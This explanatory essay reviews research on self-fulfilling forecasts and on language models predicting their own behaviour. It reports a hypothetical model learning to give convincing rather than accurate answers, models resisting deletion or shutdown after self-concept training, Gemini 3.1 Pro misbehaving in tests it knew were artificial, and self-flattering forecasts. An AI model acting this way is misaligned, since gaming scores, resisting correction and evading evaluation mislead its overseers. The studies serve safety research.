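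Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small reward for accuracy. Patients have an 80% chance of surviving with extra care and 10% without it, so extra care raises expected utility by 0.7. Suppose the model also receives 0.5 × (1 − its Brier score). Honest forecasts earn an average of 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 1.22. A misleading forecast that leads the doctors to withhold care earns at most 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.56 on average. The accuracy reward is safe because its maximum, 0.5, is smaller than the 0.7 gained from extra care.

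This requires the decision-maker to know a lower bound on that difference and to choose whatever looks best given the forecasts. It also requires a good measure of utility, which Hudson considers hard to specify in general. The payment could also be wrong if the outcome changed what the decision-maker wanted or how they reported it.

Boeken and colleagues' other solution removes the reward for predictability. The manager gains by exaggerating because the Brier score includes f(r)(1 − f(r)). Subtracting this term would leave a penalty of (r − f(r))², which is zero for every self-confirming report. The company doesn't know f, but it can estimate this penalty by observing the outcome at least twice under the same forecast.

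With two independent outcomes, the estimate is the product of the two errors. Suppose two workers with the same response function each receive the manager's forecast r. If both finish, his penalty is (1 − r)². If neither does, it is r². If only one finishes, he receives a reward of r(1 − r). His expected penalty is exactly (r − f(r))², which is about 0.02 for a report of 94% and zero for the self-confirming report of 72%. Individual payments vary widely, but that variation doesn't change which report is best on average.

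The method fails if the workers influence each other or respond differently to the forecast. It also assumes that a correct forecast exists. In the hospital with only one forecast, a report of 70% would still have the smallest error, and the patient would still go without extra care.

### Having a model forecast its own next forecast

Some outcomes arrive too late for developers to use in training. In 2026 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a proposal for models that pursue only rewards they will receive soon. Arun's *Recursive forecasting* describes a hypothetical model that forecasts well a month ahead but poorly three months ahead. During training, its developers could check its short-range forecasts against events, but they graded its long-range answers immediately on how convincing they looked, so the model learned to make those answers convincing.

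The proposal replaces a long-range forecast with a chain of short-range ones. For an election in November:

1. In August, the model forecasts what it will say in September.
2. In September, it forecasts what it will say in October, and the developers score the August forecast against this answer.
3. In October, it forecasts the election result, and they score the September forecast.
4. In November, they score the October forecast against the result.

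The October model has an incentive to forecast the election accurately, so the September model has an incentive to predict an accurate forecast, and so does the August model. The August model can't do better by predicting a mistake in September, because the September model should be able to avoid any mistake the August model can predict.

A bias that all the models share can spoil this, because it accumulates with each link in the chain. Suppose each model is biased towards optimistic answers, so that it weighs a one-percentage-point increase in its forecast equally with 0.001 points of score. Under the Brier score, it then adds five percentage points to whatever it expects the next answer to be. If the candidate's true chance is 50%, the forecast is 55% in October, 60% in September and 65% in August.

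Arun notes that the bias compounds exponentially under the logarithmic score. With the same preference, the model multiplies a small probability by about 1.11 at each link, so a true chance of 1% becomes about 1.4% after three links and 7.6% after twenty. This growth slows as the forecast approaches 100%. Over a short chain, the bias can be larger under the Brier score, which would turn the same 1% into 16% after three links.

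Not every error accumulates. If the model cannot forecast the election well, this affects the chain only once, in October. Training should also reduce a shared bias, because every link produces an error that the developers can penalise. For this to work, the model has to believe that they will penalise these errors, and they have to keep control of the rewards and the final measurement. Arun also warns against training another model to produce favourable forecasts, since it might learn to tamper with the measurement.

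The chain gives no protection if the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose the final question is whether the manager's worker will finish her task, and she reads only the October forecast. The October model scores best by saying 94%, although her chance is then only 80%. In August and September, the model correctly predicts that it will say 94% and receives perfect scores. The only evidence of a problem comes in November, when the outcome is known, and one outcome can hardly distinguish 94% from 80%. The problem may be worse if the model takes other actions between forecasts, because it then has more ways to bring about what it predicted.

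### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Arun also gives an example in which the final forecast is accurate. Several AI companies ask a shared system whether their competitors will release new models cautiously over the next six months. The system forecasts that most will speed up. Each company concludes that it would only lose influence by holding back, so it speeds up too. The forecast comes true, but the companies might have stayed cautious if the system had predicted caution.

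Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues made a similar objection about medicine in 2025, and Boeken and colleagues take it up. Suppose, for example, that a hospital stops intensive treatment when a patient's predicted chance of dying is above 70%. The actual chance is 40% with treatment and 90% without it, so forecasts of 40% and 90% are both self-confirming. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for the 90% forecast and 0.24 for the 40% forecast. A model optimised only for its score would therefore forecast 90%, and more patients would die as a result.

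A model trained to treat outcomes as fixed might settle on either forecast, depending on where it started. Boeken and colleagues' corrected penalty is zero for both. Conditional forecasts would show the doctors that treatment helps, but somebody has to think to ask for them and make sure the model's answers are honest.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. They suggest that people could use a model that reports fixed points only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. To do this, people would have to know a good deal about f, but in the paper's setting only the forecaster knows f.

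## Language models' forecasts of their own behaviour

Researchers can ask a language model what it would do, then run it and compare. They can also restart it from the same point hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a person. This makes it easier to distinguish whether the model's forecasts match its behaviour from whether making a forecast changes that behaviour, which is the effect the response function f(q) describes. A forecast's accuracy doesn't show how much it influenced the behaviour, because a model could forecast well without influencing itself at all, or influence itself strongly with forecasts that are badly wrong.

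### Whether models know how they will behave

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found signs that models know how they would behave. They asked models about hypothetical replies, such as whether the next number they would give in a sequence would be even, or what the second letter of their answer would be. They then gave the models the actual prompts in separate conversations and compared the replies with the predictions. At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. On sets of questions that the models hadn't trained on, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

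An observer could also learn to predict a model from examples of its behaviour, so Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its forecasts changed to match, even though they hadn't trained it to forecast the new behaviour. They concluded that models have some access to their own tendencies that an observer lacks. However, the trained models still struggled to predict longer outputs, such as stories.

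Blandfort and Pawar (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Strangers to Themselves*. They ran nine models from six developers on nine tests of behaviours such as sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. They tested three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made twelve entries.

Each test has many conditions. In the sycophancy test, the conditions are exam subjects, and the model forecasts how often it will abandon a correct answer in each subject when the user disagrees. Blandfort and Pawar scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

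| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The same record, read by a different model | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions, asked about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
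| The exact test questions, average of what other models forecast about themselves | +0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

A model that has seen the exact questions can forecast its behaviour moderately well. But it is no more accurate when asked about itself than when asked about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' forecasts about themselves predict its behaviour better than its own forecasts do. A model's forecasts also fit its own behaviour (+0.27) only slightly better than other models' behaviour (+0.25). So the forecasts mostly reflect a general idea of how AI assistants behave.

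The models' similarity could explain this result on the capability test. They find the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation is specific to one model, so there is little individual behaviour to forecast. But on some of the rule-breaking tests about 97% of that variation is specific to one model, and the models didn't forecast it well either. Forecasts based on the exact questions did add a little information that other models' behaviour didn't contain, though Blandfort and Pawar point out that this could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

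The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. For harmful behaviours, models given only a description forecast a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Some models gave forecasts of zero. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, forecast that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject. The three most advanced models were not detectably better at forecasting their own behaviour than the smaller ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

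The two studies are compatible because they test different abilities. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict a simple feature of one reply, while Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked models without this training to predict a rate across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the earlier training on four models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single replies rose from 46% to 74%, but when it predicted rates from a description, the correlation between predicted and actual rates only rose from +0.18 to +0.19.

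They suggest an explanation, which they haven't tested. When a model reads a prompt, the internal activity that produces its reply already contains information about that reply, and training can teach the model to report it. But no single prompt produces activity that represents how often the model would give way across a hundred arguments. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) supports the idea that internal activity contains information about what the model will do. Its experiments used a simple statistical method to predict, from that activity, how likely a model was to behave in a given way later in the same output, and the predictions were much better than chance. A model may therefore have information about its future behaviour without being able to state it.

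### Forecasts of success at a task

Every model that Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) was overconfident about its ability to complete tasks, but most could tell to some extent which ones they would complete. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

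Language models can be overconfident even after they have attempted a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated after each attempt how likely it was that they had succeeded. In the worst case, a Gemini model's average estimate was 77% and its success rate was 22%. Because the agents made these estimates after acting, the error can't come from a forecast that changed what they did. Rewarding accurate confidence estimates during training, as Damani and colleagues did, might reduce it.

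Barkan and colleagues also found a way that a forecast of success could affect behaviour. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so overconfidence led to poor decisions. This resembles the agent that avoids puzzles because it expects to fail at them, except that the models were too optimistic. When the models could look back on failures, some lowered their estimates and made much better decisions. But the failures also gave them evidence about the tasks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. A forecast of success may also lead a model to take on a task without making it more likely to succeed.

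### Whether a statement changes what the model does next

Everything a model has written in a conversation becomes part of the input for its next reply. A forecast it has stated could therefore influence its later behaviour even if it has nothing like embarrassment or a stake in being right.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) tested whether models act on their stated intentions. Eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, rated statements about a particular policy, such as keeping to their own judgement or deferring to others when uncertain. They then did a task that measured the corresponding behaviour. The sycophancy task, for example, measured how often a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing someone else's conflicting opinion. The ratings and the task were in the same conversation in half the runs and in separate conversations in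 the rest. The table shows the correlation between stated intentions or attitudes and behaviour.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The results for honesty and implicit bias hardly depended on whether the model could see its earlier answers. The negative figures for bias mean that models with stronger intentions to be unbiased made more stereotyped associations. For sycophancy, the models' ratings were linked to their behaviour only within the same conversation. The models gave fairly similar ratings in both settings, but their behaviour in one setting didn't predict their behaviour in the other, so answering the questionnaire had changed what they did.

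Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a self-referential forecast, and it includes a group that acts without first stating anything. But the models rated a policy the researchers had named and didn't give a probability of following it. Kocielnik and colleagues note that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it. Reading the description of the policy without answering might have had the same effect.

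In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) separated the effect of a model's answer from the effect of the question by writing the answer himself. He asked each of 22 open-weight models a yes/no question such as "Is chess a sport?", inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's own reply, and then asked a different question about the same topic. The two conversations differed only in that one word, so any difference in the second answer had to come from it.

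The inserted answer shifted the next one. Armstrong traced the effect to one pattern of internal activity that the models share across topics. Suppressing this pattern removed at least 83% of the effect in every model. But a first "Yes" could make a second "Yes" more or less likely, depending on the two questions, and in one model, changing the opening instructions reversed how the model used the pattern. If forecasts work in the same way, f could rise in one setting and fall in another for the same model. However, Armstrong compared "Yes" with "No" rather than with no inserted answer, and he studied opinions rather than actions.

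Merely asking a model for its confidence seems to have little effect on its answers. In *Darmok* (2026), a paper on a system for solving cryptic crosswords, researchers ran two models on 463 clues with and without a request for a confidence score. Claude's answers matched on about 96% of the clues they could compare, about as often as when they ran the same prompt twice. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found no change in accuracy on eight tasks. However, these tasks have right answers, which leaves less room for influence than a choice does, and a confidence score given after an answer can't affect it.

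Asking a model a question can also change its internal state, whatever the question is about. *Don't Ask* (2026) measured a model's internal state before and after asking it to rate that state. The rating question shifted the state, but unrelated questions also shifted it, on average in the same direction. Researchers who compare models that make a forecast with models that are asked nothing could therefore mistake the effect of being asked any question for the effect of forecasting.

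Researchers usually add a third group to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), some agents were told partway through a task to commit to a strategy, others received neutral text of the same length, and a control group received nothing. A measure of variation between runs was 28% lower after the commitment instruction than after the neutral text. The difference between the commitment group and the control group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An experiment on forecasts could use the same design, although being told to commit to a strategy is different from predicting one's own behaviour.

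### Training a model on descriptions of itself

If a statement can influence the rest of a conversation, training a model on thousands of them could have a more lasting effect. Blandfort and Pawar encountered this effect when they tried to teach four models to predict their own answers. They measured how often each model answered "yes" to various kinds of question, then trained it to state those rates. A typical training example showed several questions and asked how many out of 100 like them the model would answer with "yes", with the measured rate as the correct reply.

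After training, every model was better at predicting how strongly it favoured "yes" on new kinds of question. But the training also changed how strongly the models favoured "yes", by an average of 27 percentage points for Llama-3.3-70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-72B, 5 for Gemma-4-31B and 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A model might therefore learn to describe behaviour that the same training has changed. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. It is the same problem as in the Duolingo forecast, except that here the forecast changes the behaviour by changing the model.

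A record of a model's behaviour would be self-confirming if a model trained to state it then behaved as recorded. Blandfort and Pawar could look for such a record by repeatedly measuring the model's new behaviour and training it on the results, but they report only one round. They say that the less a model's behaviour moved, the closer it came to a self-confirming record. Gemma fits this claim, with a correlation of about 0.95 between its forecasts and its new behaviour, but DeepSeek's behaviour moved least and its correlation was the lowest, at 0.72. Llama's results are also puzzling, because Blandfort and Pawar write that its forecasts partly describe its behaviour before training, yet in their table the forecasts match its new behaviour more closely than they match the record it was trained on.

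Some apparent gains in self-knowledge had another cause. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's forecasts and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after training. But forecasts based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more like the other models. The improvements also didn't consistently carry over to other tests.

It isn't clear that learning the forecasts caused the changes in behaviour, because fine-tuning a model on almost any text can alter it in unintended ways. A better test would be to train a model on another model's rates, presented as its own. If its behaviour moved towards those rates, the forecasts would be self-fulfilling. If it moved just as far in some other direction, the change would be a side effect of training.

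Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, found changes that did follow the content of the training. They made five versions of each of five open-weight models, each taught a different idea of what "I" refers to: the model's weights (its trained parameters), the running process, the family of related models, its goal or its preferences. They trained each of the 25 versions on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model is and when it would cease to exist, and used another model to check that the dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

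They then described a proposal to end one of these five things and asked the model whether it approved. Models that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The equivalent increase was 52 points for models that identified with the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. In most cases the models became more willing to accept the loss of things they hadn't learned to identify with, so they hadn't become more resistant in general.

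Other choices also depended on what the model identified with. The original models approved 47% of proposals to shut them down and hand their work to an identical copy. Models that identified with their weights approved 74%, since the same weights would survive in the copy, but only 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model. When asked how to configure a successor, the original models chose to make it a continuation of themselves in 4% of cases, compared with 43% to 48% for models that identified with their family, goal or preferences.

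Hao and Ho also cite work by James Chua and colleagues, who trained models to claim to be conscious and found that the models' preferences about shutdown, monitoring and autonomy changed. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that first-person training text affected other measures, including how often a model answers "I don't know".

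These results are good evidence that self-descriptions can shape a model's choices, but Hao and Ho's dialogues described what the model is and included no probability forecasts of its behaviour that could come true. The choices were also multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and each version of the model came from a single training run. An answer that the model would reject its own deletion is in effect a prediction of its behaviour, and Blandfort and Pawar give reasons to doubt such predictions.

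### Language models as self-predictors

According to an argument from July 2026, self-prediction is the basis of everything a language model does. Language models learn by predicting text. When a model can use tools, its predictions have consequences, which return to it as new input. It also deals with people who form expectations about it, so it benefits from modelling itself as they see it. On this view, the resulting system acts by predicting what it will do, without needing a separate reward or goal.

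An action is then a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the system holds it, as in *FixDT*. A goal is something the system expects to happen and that depends on its actions. "I will drink some water" can be an action and "I will be hydrated" a goal, whereas "the sun will rise" is neither. One acknowledged limitation is that this doesn't yet cover long-term goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

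Its main example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In safety tests, the model often recognised that a scenario was artificial and behaved badly anyway. It misbehaved more when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation than when it thought it was a trap. The argument is that a system with fixed goals should want the same outcome in each case, whereas a predictor does whatever best fits the situation it believes it is in. But a system that wanted to give its testers what they were looking for would also behave differently in a puzzle and a trap.

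The claim that models predict themselves is trivially true for a single word. If a model gives a word a probability of 70%, and the software picks words according to the model's probabilities, the word appears 70% of the time. Every such forecast is accurate because f(q) = q by design. The stronger claim is that a model's behaviour over a whole conversation or task follows from what it expects itself to do.

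The findings on self-descriptions fit this claim, but they also fit a simpler account, in which models stay consistent with whatever text they have seen, whether or not it includes a prediction. Kocielnik and colleagues' models acted on the policy they had just rated, and Hao and Ho's models protected whatever they had learned to call "I".

Blandfort and Pawar's results are harder to reconcile with the claim that models act as they expect to act. If the claim is true, and models have learned to model themselves, they should be able to forecast their own behaviour better than the behaviour of AI agents in general. Each model might instead do what it thinks a typical AI assistant would do, so that a general forecast guides it. But this wouldn't explain why models with much the same general idea of an assistant behave very differently from one another when they use tools. Another possibility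 is that models can't put into words the predictions that guide their behaviour. The evidence from internal activity makes this plausible, but the claim would then be harder to test, since a model's stated forecasts would no longer count against it.

### How to measure a model's response function

None of these experiments compares how a model acts after stating the probability of its own act with how a control group acts after stating nothing. Binder and colleagues deliberately tested behaviour in a separate conversation from the forecast. Blandfort and Pawar assume in their analysis that asking a model about its behaviour doesn't influence that behaviour, though they recognise that the effect of questions on people is a reason to doubt this.

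Measuring f directly would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a task in which a model sometimes gives way to a user who is wrong, and insert a forecast of how likely it is to do so into the model's own turn, as Armstrong did with "Yes" and "No". Running forecasts of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% 400 times each would usually measure how often the model gives way after each forecast to within about five percentage points.

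One control group would state no forecast, and another would answer an unrelated question of the same length. A third could see the same figure presented as a forecast about AI agents in general. If this changed the model's behaviour as much as a forecast attributed to the model did, the model would be responding to a hint about what is normal rather than to its own forecast. The model would also need to make some forecasts itself, because researchers can use inserted figures to learn which forecasts would come true, but not which of them the model would choose.
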